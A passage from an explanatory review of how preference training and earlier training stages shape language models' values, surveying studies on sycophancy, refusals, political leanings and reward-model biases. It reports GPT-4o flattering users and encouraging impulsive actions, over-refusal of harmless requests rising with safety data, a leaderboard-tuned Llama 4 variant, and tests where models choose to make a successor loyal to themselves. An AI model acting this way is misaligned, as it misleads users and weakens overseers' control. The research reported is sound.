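The honest speaker says "terrible", the kind one says "good", and the one in between says "not amazing", as people often do. In the full version, $\phi$ is the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. Three other weights measure how much the speaker cares about informing the listener, pleasing them and projecting that balance.

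As expected, both starting models put more weight on informing after training on UltraFeedback and more on pleasing after HH-RLHF, most clearly with DPO. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset. Qwen put more weight on informing than Llama did with every combination of dataset and algorithm. With DPO, Qwen's $\phi$ came close to 1 on both datasets, while Llama's stayed more balanced. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of preference training.

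This experiment probably understates the effect of the feedback signal. Alibaba and Meta had already trained the two starting models to be assistants. The four PPO runs also shared one reward model, ArmoRM, whose developers had trained it partly on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. In those runs the dataset supplied the prompts and example answers but not the judgements, so only the four DPO runs compare two sets of preferences. All four PPO runs ended with $\phi$ at about 0.7, as one would expect if a shared reward moved different models towards the same balance.

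### Training on one value at a time

UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF differ in their prompts, their answers and their judges, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues isolated the standard in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026). They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and not moralising. A Qwen model read 334,610 preference pairs from six public datasets and marked which answer in each pair better followed each value.

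For 49 of the values, they found enough pairs to build a training set of 4,000 without using any pair twice. After some supervised fine-tuning on examples that involved none of the values, they trained four base models from the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 families on one value at a time. They tested every trained model on all 66 values, using scenarios in which two values recommend different actions.

The measure is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved. A model that scores 0.60 on a value before training and 0.72 afterwards has gained 0.12 of a possible 0.40, or 30%. On average, training achieved 26% to 42% of the possible improvement on the intended value, depending on the model and method.

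Preference training also changed values it wasn't targeting. On the raw scale from 0 to 1, it moved the smaller Qwen model by 0.17 on the value it was learning and by an average of 0.10, up or down, on each of the others. In the worst case, training on one value cut the model's score on another by 79%.

These side effects are hard to foresee from the wording of a value. Liu and colleagues tried to predict them from how similar the values' written definitions were, but the predictions correlated with the results at only 0.05. Predictions based on the model's internal activity while it supported or opposed each value reached 0.45, out of a best possible score of about 0.89. Citizens or employees who approve a charter clause by clause therefore can't tell from the text what else the model will learn from it.

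The side effects were similar in all four models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 under preference training. So the same signal seems to change different models in similar ways, even if they still end up behaving differently, as they did in Murthy and colleagues' experiment. One reason for caution is that the same Qwen model labelled the pairs, wrote the scenarios and judged the answers, so the results depend on how Qwen interprets each value.

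Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, got much weaker effects from a similar method. They trained eight open models on 15 values, such as empathy, fairness and humour, asked for essays, raps and other texts on 212 political issues, and counted how often the answers expressed the intended value:

| Model | Untrained | System prompt only | Training only | Both |
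|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |
| OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

One line of instructions changed a finished assistant's behaviour far more than training on thousands of preference pairs did. This is hard to reconcile with Maiya and colleagues' finding that training shaped a model's character better than instructions did, though their method used much more than existing preference pairs. The test also differs from Liu and colleagues' test. A model has little occasion to show humour in an essay on cryptocurrency, whereas it has to choose in a conflict scenario.

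The size of the penalty $\lambda$ partly explains the signal's weak effect. Arora and colleagues used a common default of 0.1 for these figures. When they reduced it to 0.01 and kept the system prompt, the share of answers that expressed honesty rose from 25% to 59%, and the share that expressed fairness rose from 47% to 82%. An experiment may therefore find a small effect of the signal just because it used a large penalty.

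### Length, formatting and refusals

A preference pair can teach a model only about features that differ between its two answers. Almost any two answers differ in length, so even a slight preference for longer ones adds up over a dataset. If raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the reward gap is only 0.20, but with $\lambda = 0.05$ a model that used to write the longer answer half the time will write it 98% of the time.

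Real models respond in much the same way to both length and formatting. OpenAI's summaries grew longer, and Geng and colleagues' model filled its answers with headings. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues rewarded models only for length, and this reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary preference training.

Refusal rates also track the feedback signal closely. For Llama 2, Meta kept its helpfulness data fixed and fine-tuned six versions with anything from none to all of its safety data. More safety data made the model safer, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous from 15% to 27%. Needless refusals of ordinary requests stayed below 0.1%, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the increase. Meta varied example answers rather than preference pairs, but Gaebler and colleagues found the same trade-off when they changed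 the weight on helpfulness in a reward.

A feedback signal that doesn't mention safety can still change how often a model refuses harmful instructions. Arora and colleagues tested their models on 500 such instructions. Models steered towards empathy, honesty or respect for the law refused more often than before, while those steered towards violence or deception refused less often. Models steered towards creativity refused least. All of these models were also given a system prompt, so the training may account for only part of the change.

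### Agreeing with the user

Recent measurements suggest that the effect of preference training on sycophancy depends heavily on the prompt and the training recipe. Many researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy, reasoning that people like to be agreed with.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies got the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the questions where the reward favoured it, and less common on the rest.

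An average can hide how much behaviour changes. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and the reward is 0.5 higher for agreement on 35% of questions and 0.5 higher for correction on the rest. With $\lambda = 0.25$, agreement rises to 76% on the first group and falls to 5% on the second. The average over all questions is still 30%, although the model now behaves very differently on nearly every one.

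Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy before and after the preference stage of three small open models:

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 53% → 48% | 61% → 64% | 51% → 45% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 92% → 92% | 80% → 82% | 85% → 92% |
| Validates or spares the user in personal matters | 77% → 74% | 84% → 88% | 75% → 74% |

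The preference stage raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by about four percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning came in OLMo 3's final stage, which used verifiable rewards, where the share of cases in which the model sided with the user rose from 82% to 94%. Rewarding correct answers instead of preferred ones evidently doesn't guarantee a less sycophantic model.

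These figures don't clear human raters, though, because the preference pairs for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 didn't come from human judgements.

Even similar training recipes can change behaviour in opposite directions. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer but made OLMo 2 more likely to, although Ai2 had built the two preference datasets in nearly the same way.

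*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that in three human preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, the preferred answers are on average only slightly more validating than the rejected ones. The difference is often largest where the user deserves agreement, and a model that learned to agree only in those cases would be a better assistant.

### When popularity is the target

Two incidents from April 2025 show what can happen when a developer gives users' approval more weight. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, compare two anonymous answers and vote for one. The votes produce a ranking that companies use in their marketing. When Meta released its open-weight Llama 4 models, it announced that one of them, Maverick, ranked second in the Arena.

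Meta had earned that score with an experimental version "optimized for conversationality", which nobody could download. The Arena published more than 2,000 of that version's contests, which showed long, excitable answers full of emojis. The Arena said that Meta had not interpreted its rules as the Arena expected, and it changed the rules. It then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

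The two versions of Llama 4 ended up 30 places apart, seemingly mostly because of how they talked. Anyone who chose Llama 4 for its rank got a model with a different standard from the one that earned the rank. Meta hasn't published the training recipe for the experimental version, so outsiders can't tell whether it trained on votes, on a reward model that imitated them, or on example answers in a popular style.

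Later that month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The company said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI later wrote that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The usual tests hadn't caught the problem, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

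OpenAI changed several things at once, so this was not a controlled experiment, but the result fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that reward models favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Someone who asks about their own business plan has a stake in the verdict that a hired rater lacks. Arena visitors, ChatGPT users and participants in projects like PRISM all judge answers to their own questions, so giving users more say could also produce more flattery. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture by having prompt writers and strangers rate the same answers and training a model on each set of ratings.

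### Moral and political stances

Stances on moral and political questions seem to change less as a by-product of ordinary preference data. Few pairs in a general dataset contrast two positions on abortion or taxes, and if raters split evenly on those that do, the reward gap is zero. Anthropic's own constitution and the American public's, for instance, produced models with similar political leanings. Arora and colleagues found that assistants steered towards deception most often expressed transparency and accountability in their essays. (How much of this stability comes from earlier training is a separate dispute.)

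A model's stances change when someone targets them with the feedback signal, as Gaebler and colleagues did by reweighting political arguments. So a developer who picks a general-purpose dataset mostly chooses the model's manner and how readily it refuses requests, while one who writes political criteria into the reward can also choose its political positions.

The separation isn't complete, because rewarding a style can also change which stance the model takes. Suppose the religious replies to the grieving user are always longer than the secular ones, and raters who don't care about religion pick the longer reply 55% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the share of religious replies rises from 10% to 86%.

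## Do values come from preference training or from earlier stages?

Many open projects control only the last part of training. They download a company's base model, fine-tune it on example answers from another company's model, and then train it on preference pairs. If the earlier stages have already determined how the model talks about immigration or religion, the project's choice of raters or charter matters much less than its organisers think.

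The formula for the reward gap helps here. Rearranged, it gives the final probability $p$ that a model takes some stance:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{\text{reward gap}}{\lambda}$$

The first term on the right comes from pretraining, which produces the base model, and from supervised fine-tuning. Preference training adds the second term. If the preference pairs create no reward gap between two stances, the model keeps the split it already had between them. The questions are then how big the gap is in practice and whether it depends on the base model.

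### How supervised fine-tuning sets a stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances through post-training. They took 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Averaging these estimates over a topic gives a profile such as 20% support, 75% neutral and 5% opposition. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements and agreed with 92%.

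Researchers fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains people's real conversations with ChatGPT. Alpaca contains simple tasks that an older OpenAI model wrote and answered. Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca left that share almost unchanged and raised the share of answers supporting immigration by 15 points.

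The models were copying their data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset's makers set out to teach political views. Bhatia and colleagues sorted 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62% were refusals, which they trace to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. OpenAI's own post-training probably taught GPT-3.5 to refuse, so one project's supervised training can pass on the results of another company's preference training.

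In 2026 a team at Google DeepMind found something similar in much larger closed models. The team gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning. The resulting models scored much like the finished products on tests of safety, cheating and behaviour in ethical dilemmas. The team had not expected this and warned against assuming that it holds for other model families.

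### Ordinary pairs and contrasting pairs

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference. They concluded that preference training rarely changes the stances set by supervised fine-tuning. In most preference pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style.

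This could be a fact about the methods or about the data. To find out, they made pairs that did differ in stance. A Qwen model wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one set of runs the supporting answer was always the chosen one, and in another the opposing answer was. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Topic | Method | Change in support, UltraFeedback | Change in support, contrasting pairs favouring support | Change in opposition, contrasting pairs favouring opposition |
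|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | +5 | −1 | +1 |
| Abortion | DPO | +7 | +84 | +90 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +11 | +43 | 0 |
| Immigration | PPO | +11 | 0 | +8 |
| Immigration | DPO | +2 | +53 | +46 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +18 | +15 | +2 |
| Climate action | PPO | +20 | +5 | +4 |
| Climate action | DPO | +1 | +44 | +57 |
| Climate action | SimPO | +27 | +24 | +2 |

The last two columns are for the smallest Llama model after WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues don't name the model behind the UltraFeedback figures.

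The clearest contrast is in the DPO rows, where support changed by at most 7 points with ordinary pairs but by 44 to 84 points with pairs that favoured support. On abortion, DPO could push the model almost all the way to support or opposition, which erased most of the neutrality it had learned from WildChat. Racism was an exception, because the model's support for it fell by 7 points when the pairs favoured support.

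The other two methods fit the conclusion less well. SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points on UltraFeedback, compared with only 24 on pairs that expressly favoured it. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect of ordinary data "minimal", which seems too weak. Neutral answers also became rarer in all nine UltraFeedback comparisons. This may be a side effect of style, since UltraFeedback rewards following instructions, and a model that refuses less often will take a stance more often.

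Training with PPO on the contrasting pairs hardly shifted the models' values. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and they got larger shifts when they reduced it. But their penalty was already 0.05, the level at which a slight preference for longer answers was enough to make religious replies the norm in the grief example. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain more, since it was 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. These are common settings for the three methods, but they make it hard to tell whether PPO preserves values or the training just hadn't progressed far enough to change them. For models fine-tuned on Alpaca, the paper's appendix reports large shifts with PPO, but it prints identical shifts for Llama and Qwen, so at least one set must be wrong.

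### Five training paths

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly controlled the mix of opinions in the training data. (They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who trained models on one value at a time.) They used American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differ, with 200 questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They reworded half of the questions for training and kept the other half to test whether a leaning spreads to new questions. For each pair of groups, they made 11 datasets in which the first group's opinions ranged from 0% to 100% of the examples.

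Three base models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, followed five paths:

- supervised fine-tuning only
- supervised fine-tuning, then DPO
- supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO
- supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO
- supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO, then DPO.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning that trains a model only on differences in reward between several answers to the same question. Moonshot's method for Kimi K2 also does this.

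The agreement score is $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the questions on which the model gives each group's most common answer. Suppose a model gives the Democrats' most common answer on 60 questions, the Republicans' on 30 and neither on 10. Its Democratic agreement score is 60/90, or 0.67. A score of 0.5 means the model matches both groups equally often.

On questions covered in training, models from all five paths leaned further than their data did, by 5.5 to 14.2 points on average, depending on the model and the groups. Some of this could come from counting only the model's most probable answer, since a model that gave the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question would score 1.0. But Liu and colleagues still found the effect when they used the full probabilities. On new questions, the models leaned the same way but less strongly.

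DPO and GRPO gave political leanings to models that supervised fine-tuning had left roughly neutral, which qualifies the findings of *Value Drifts*. The result also fits the explanation that ordinary preference pairs contain too little contrast, because every example in these datasets was an explicit opinion.

Liu and colleagues also tested how hard it is to undo a partisan leaning. They made 11 Llama models with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99 and trained each one further on every mixture. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought all 11 to an even score when the new data was roughly balanced. After DPO on balanced data, the models stayed close to their starting scores, and the most partisan ones needed data with a clear majority of opposing opinions to reach an even score.

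The formula predicts this. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the shares in its data, so balanced examples pull it towards 50% from any starting point. Balanced preference pairs give a reward gap of zero, so they leave the model unchanged. As in the chaplaincy example, the majority needed depends on the penalty $\lambda$. To bring a model that gives the Democratic answer 95% of the time down to 50%, about 57% of the pairs would have to favour the Republican answer with $\lambda = 0.1$, and 95% with $\lambda = 1$.

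On some paths with GRPO, no mixture restored the balance. When a model always gives the Democratic answer, all its answers receive the same reward, so GRPO can't shift it toward the Republican one.

Liu and colleagues partly reversed the changes that the last training stage had made to a model's parameters. In a model that this stage had turned from Republican-leaning to Democratic, 59% of the Democratic answers flipped back, compared with only 1% in a model that had leaned Democratic all along. This matters to anyone who builds on somebody else's model, because two models with the same score today can react very differently to later changes, such as the compression that seems to have brought back refusals in R1 1776.

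They also had models with opposite leanings answer ordinary test questions, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on only those answers. The smaller models picked up their teachers' leanings in every combination tested. Filtering out political text wouldn't prevent this. Open models that are trained to reason on mathematics solutions from another company's model, as Olmo 3 Think partly was, may therefore pick up that model's leanings too.

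We can't tell from the study what pretraining contributed. Before any fine-tuning, the base models chose the first option, whatever it was, on about 95% or more of the questions, so Liu and colleagues did not score their opinions.

### Freedom and love

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how the base model influences the reward itself. Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, so the reward model may keep some of that model's leanings even after training on human judgements.

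The researchers studied ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They had each model score single words as answers to 54 variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing instead. They sorted the words using a dictionary that psychologists had validated. Words of agency, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, while words of communion, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships.

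For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just a preference for certain words. The difference was moderate. Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3. With a second dictionary, Llama-based models favoured words of authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words of care, loyalty and sanctity, but this pattern didn't consistently reverse for the worst thing.

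Different preference data could have caused this gap, so Christian and colleagues also tested the language models that the reward models were built from. They found the same gap in the assistant versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma and in the versions that had only been pretrained. They also compared the two families using the log ratio of probabilities that serves as a reward in DPO, giving more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to use. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama assistant with a Gemma assistant, at sizes up to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size.

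They then trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama assistant and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma assistant, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs from a dataset called Skywork, the gap between the two models narrowed early, leveled off about a third of the way through training, and never closed. With 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, more data made the gap smaller, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate it.

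Even that may not be enough for other models. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than the one built on Gemma. Its gap with the Llama model didn't narrow during training on Skywork and remained after 106,000 pairs. Two public reward models from another team, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs. But that team used a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's leanings too.

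Even a small reward gap inherited from the base model could have a large effect on an assistant's replies. Suppose two projects start with assistants that give the grieving user a religious reply 10% of the time, and neither project's preference pairs mention a death. One project's reward model happens to score religious replies 0.2 higher than secular ones, and the other's scores them 0.2 lower. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first assistant ends up giving religious replies 45% of the time and the second 1.5%, although no rater in either project expressed a preference about prayer.

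That example goes further than the evidence. Christian and colleagues examined one-word answers, and a model that prefers "freedom" to "love" may still give much the same advice in a full conversation as one that prefers "love", though they cite earlier work in which longer answers showed similar patterns. Their training runs covered only agency and communion, and only small models. They also didn't train assistants with the reward models and compare the assistants' behavior, so it's still unknown how much of the gap reaches users.

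### What pretraining leaves behind

The best causal evidence about pretraining concerns a different kind of value. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad course of action, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to the model itself.

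The ordinary base model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the one trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. Both then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, they chose the bad action 34% and 9% of the time, respectively. Post-training had narrowed the gap from 36 percentage points to 25.

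But the effects of pretraining didn't always last. Another model, trained on extra documents about AI systems that behave badly, started out worse than the ordinary model, at 51%, but ended up better after post-training. The post-training data was also a poor match for the test. Its safety examples mostly dealt with harmful requests from users, not with an AI's own deception or pursuit of power, so the final stage included little training on the choices being measured.

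Social stereotypes seem to form early too. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of open models on sentence pairs, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. A small OLMo 2 model acquired most of its preference for the stereotyped sentences in the first 7% of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and training with verifiable rewards then changed its overall preference very little.

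For politics, the evidence is only a correlation. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the stances in training text with the stances of the models trained on it, across eight policy issues. The two were strongly correlated (0.88), and most base models already showed the pattern. But left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones at every stage they examined, from pretraining to DPO, so the correlation can't show which stage is responsible.

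### Cannot change, or did not try

The evidence suggests that preference training can change a model's values. DPO moved stances on abortion by more than 80 points once the paired responses differed on abortion, and Liu and colleagues' models adopted the political leanings of their training data. But the datasets that most open projects use seem to contain too little contrast in values to have much effect.

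*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) tests models, including Ai2's, with an unfinished user message saying that a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The message stops just before the result. A model that only predicts text should give heads and tails equal chances, and base models mostly do. Many finished assistants give a higher chance to the side assigned to the harmless task.

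Ai2 publishes its models at each stage, so Nguyen could see when this preference appeared. In OLMo 3.1 Instruct, it was absent after supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply during DPO. In OLMo 3 Think, which also went through DPO, it never appeared. The DPO pairs for Instruct ranked replies in conversations, while those for Think contrasted a strong model's reasoning with a weak one's. The two models also differed in other ways, and the test used only 20 tasks. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that supervised fine-tuning determines all of a model's values, and it suggests that how the paired responses differ matters more than whether a model gets preference training.

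The same explanation could account for much of the gap between "freedom" and "love". A pair in which one answer has better code doesn't teach a reward model to score either word differently. Christian and colleagues' experiments show that training on general-purpose pairs doesn't reliably remove an inherited leaning. Nobody has yet tried to remove one with pairs chosen for that purpose. The same limitation applies to Murthy and colleagues' finding that the starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset.

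Contrast isn't always enough, though. PPO and SimPO barely moved the Llama model when the pairs favoured opposition, and a strongly partisan model can shrug off balanced pairs. A project that wants to change a particular value should write pairs that differ on it, make them lean the way it wants, and measure the model's stance before and after. A hospital chaplaincy could do this for prayer with a few thousand pairs. (It would have to write the answers on purpose, because those that models produce by themselves are often too alike to give raters a real choice.)

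But the chaplaincy can only contrast the values it thinks of. Its assistant will mostly keep the other values it got from the base model and from whoever wrote the supervised examples. As Christian and colleagues point out, choosing between Llama, Gemma and Qwen is therefore partly a choice of values, even if a project picks one for its speed or benchmark scores.

Projects with more money could work on the earlier stages themselves. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 processor-hours to train each base model. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, that is $40,000, far less than the human-data contract Lambert considers small. They got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last tenth of base training, so a project could start from someone else's partly trained model and pay for just that part. Their models are small by current standards, and the same work on a leading model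 would cost far more.

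## Whose views do open preference data and reward models carry?

Projects that can't pay for new judgements often download preference pairs or a finished reward model, along with any views these carry. Some researchers have audited the data to see what raters saw and picked, while others have tested reward models to see which answers score highest.

### What the data contain

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven groups of human values from journals in philosophy and related fields. Five annotators read 6,501 examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF and assigned each example a value. They labelled 37% as seeking information for a practical purpose, 31% as seeking knowledge or wisdom, and only 3% as concerning justice and the rights of people or animals.

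The team trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on three whole datasets. In a check of 500 results, it had picked the right value 84% of the time. Besides HH-RLHF, it read OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, which contain answers written with the help of web searches, and a set of instructions that GPT-4 had answered:

| Value | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
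| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

The first two columns are evidence against the view that raters care about information and not about justice. Suppose $A$ pairs show justice only in the chosen answer and $B$ pairs only in the rejected one. Pairs that show it in both add equally to each column, so if the columns are equal, $A = B$. Raters then chose the answer with justice in it as often as they rejected it, and the Bradley–Terry reward gap, $\ln(A/B)$, is zero. The figures therefore describe what the conversations are about. The zero gap is also doubtful, because the classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each conversation. The two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation differ only at the end, so in long ones the difference may fall outside those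 tokens.

The other two columns don't show which answers people preferred. For WebGPT, Obi and colleagues used the first answer in each pair, whether or not people had preferred it, and the GPT-4 set consists of example answers. They are still correct that a model has little chance to learn how to discuss rights from data that rarely mention them.

To find out what raters preferred, one has to look at how the two answers in a pair differ. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network then broke these differences down into 32 recurring features per dataset, and a language model described each feature in words. Finally, they estimated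 how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. Some of the results, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Raised an answer's chances | Lowered them |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Advising directly instead of asking a question (+7) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | A neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14) |
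| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the user's request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing (+12) | Emphasising sustainability (−34) |

Anthropic's crowdworkers wanted the model to turn down unethical requests, but Arena visitors voted against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. Reddit users in another dataset liked jokes and slang, which raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked. Many projects mix such datasets and so train their models on contradictory standards.

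The sustainability result shows how easily one can mistake a pattern in the labels for an opinion. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question, so raters were marking down irrelevant answers. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of Community Alignment's raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn from these labels to mark down answers that mention sustainability where it is relevant.

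The preferences raters can express also depend on who wrote the answers. If both answers in every pair are secular, an audit of the choices will not reveal a religious preference, even if every rater is devout. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from many models and differed mostly in style and in whether they engaged with a topic such as abortion. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed much more in content.

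The features correlate with the choices, but Movva and colleagues can't say that a feature caused a choice. The features also capture only about two-thirds of what a reward model can predict about the choices, so the method may miss some preferences.

### What reward models learn from the data

A reward model doesn't simply store its raters' preferences. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) compared two small reward models from OpenAssistant. The earlier one had learned from three datasets, and the later one from those three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked every answer in HH-RLHF for 19 features, and *SEAL* used regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the reward.

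The reward model clearly came to reflect the crowdworkers' concern about harm. Before training on HH-RLHF, it scored a harmless answer 0.85 points lower than an otherwise similar harmful one. After training, it scored the harmless answer 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

Many of their individual choices did not. The later model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs, even though it had trained on this dataset. (The paper's abstract links the 26% to pairs on which an AI labeller disagreed with people, but it is the share of all pairs.) The table divides the pairs by whether each reward model agreed with the crowdworker:

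| Earlier model | Later model | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the crowdworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% | 47% |

Revel and colleagues call the 26% "alignment resistance", which suggests a fault in the model. Some of it probably is, since rewriting answers in a more positive tone made the model depart from the human labels more often. But in the third row, GPT-4 Turbo also disagreed with the crowdworker about two times in three, and Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to noisy labels. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its crowdworkers on only 63% of a sample. A reward model that matched every label would have learned the mistakes too. If some of the 26% instead record a minority's considered view, the reward model has failed to learn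 that view.

Reward models can also exaggerate patterns in their training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models trained on the same public dataset, Skywork. The preferred answers in that dataset were somewhat more likely to have certain superficial features, and the models often relied on these features more than human judgements warranted.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched for leanings without choosing in advance what to look for. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama and about 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Of two models from the same developer, one gave its top score to "LOVE" and the other to "freedom". Christian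 and colleagues later traced this difference to the base models.

One model gave "blacks" one of its lowest scores, among words for killers and massacres, and the other put "homosexuals" near the bottom, alongside fragments of computer code. This is probably because such words appear mostly in hostile text, which raters reject, so the reward model learns to penalise the word as well as the hostility.

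The researchers then compared the models with visitors to a website called EloEverything, who had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of items taken from Wikipedia. The average rank correlation was 0.29, which roughly means that a reward model and the visitors put two items in the same order 65% of the time. Two reward models agreed about 78% of the time. Out of some 7,500 items, visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. One model ranked "Sports bra" first, and five ranked "Unconditional love" first.

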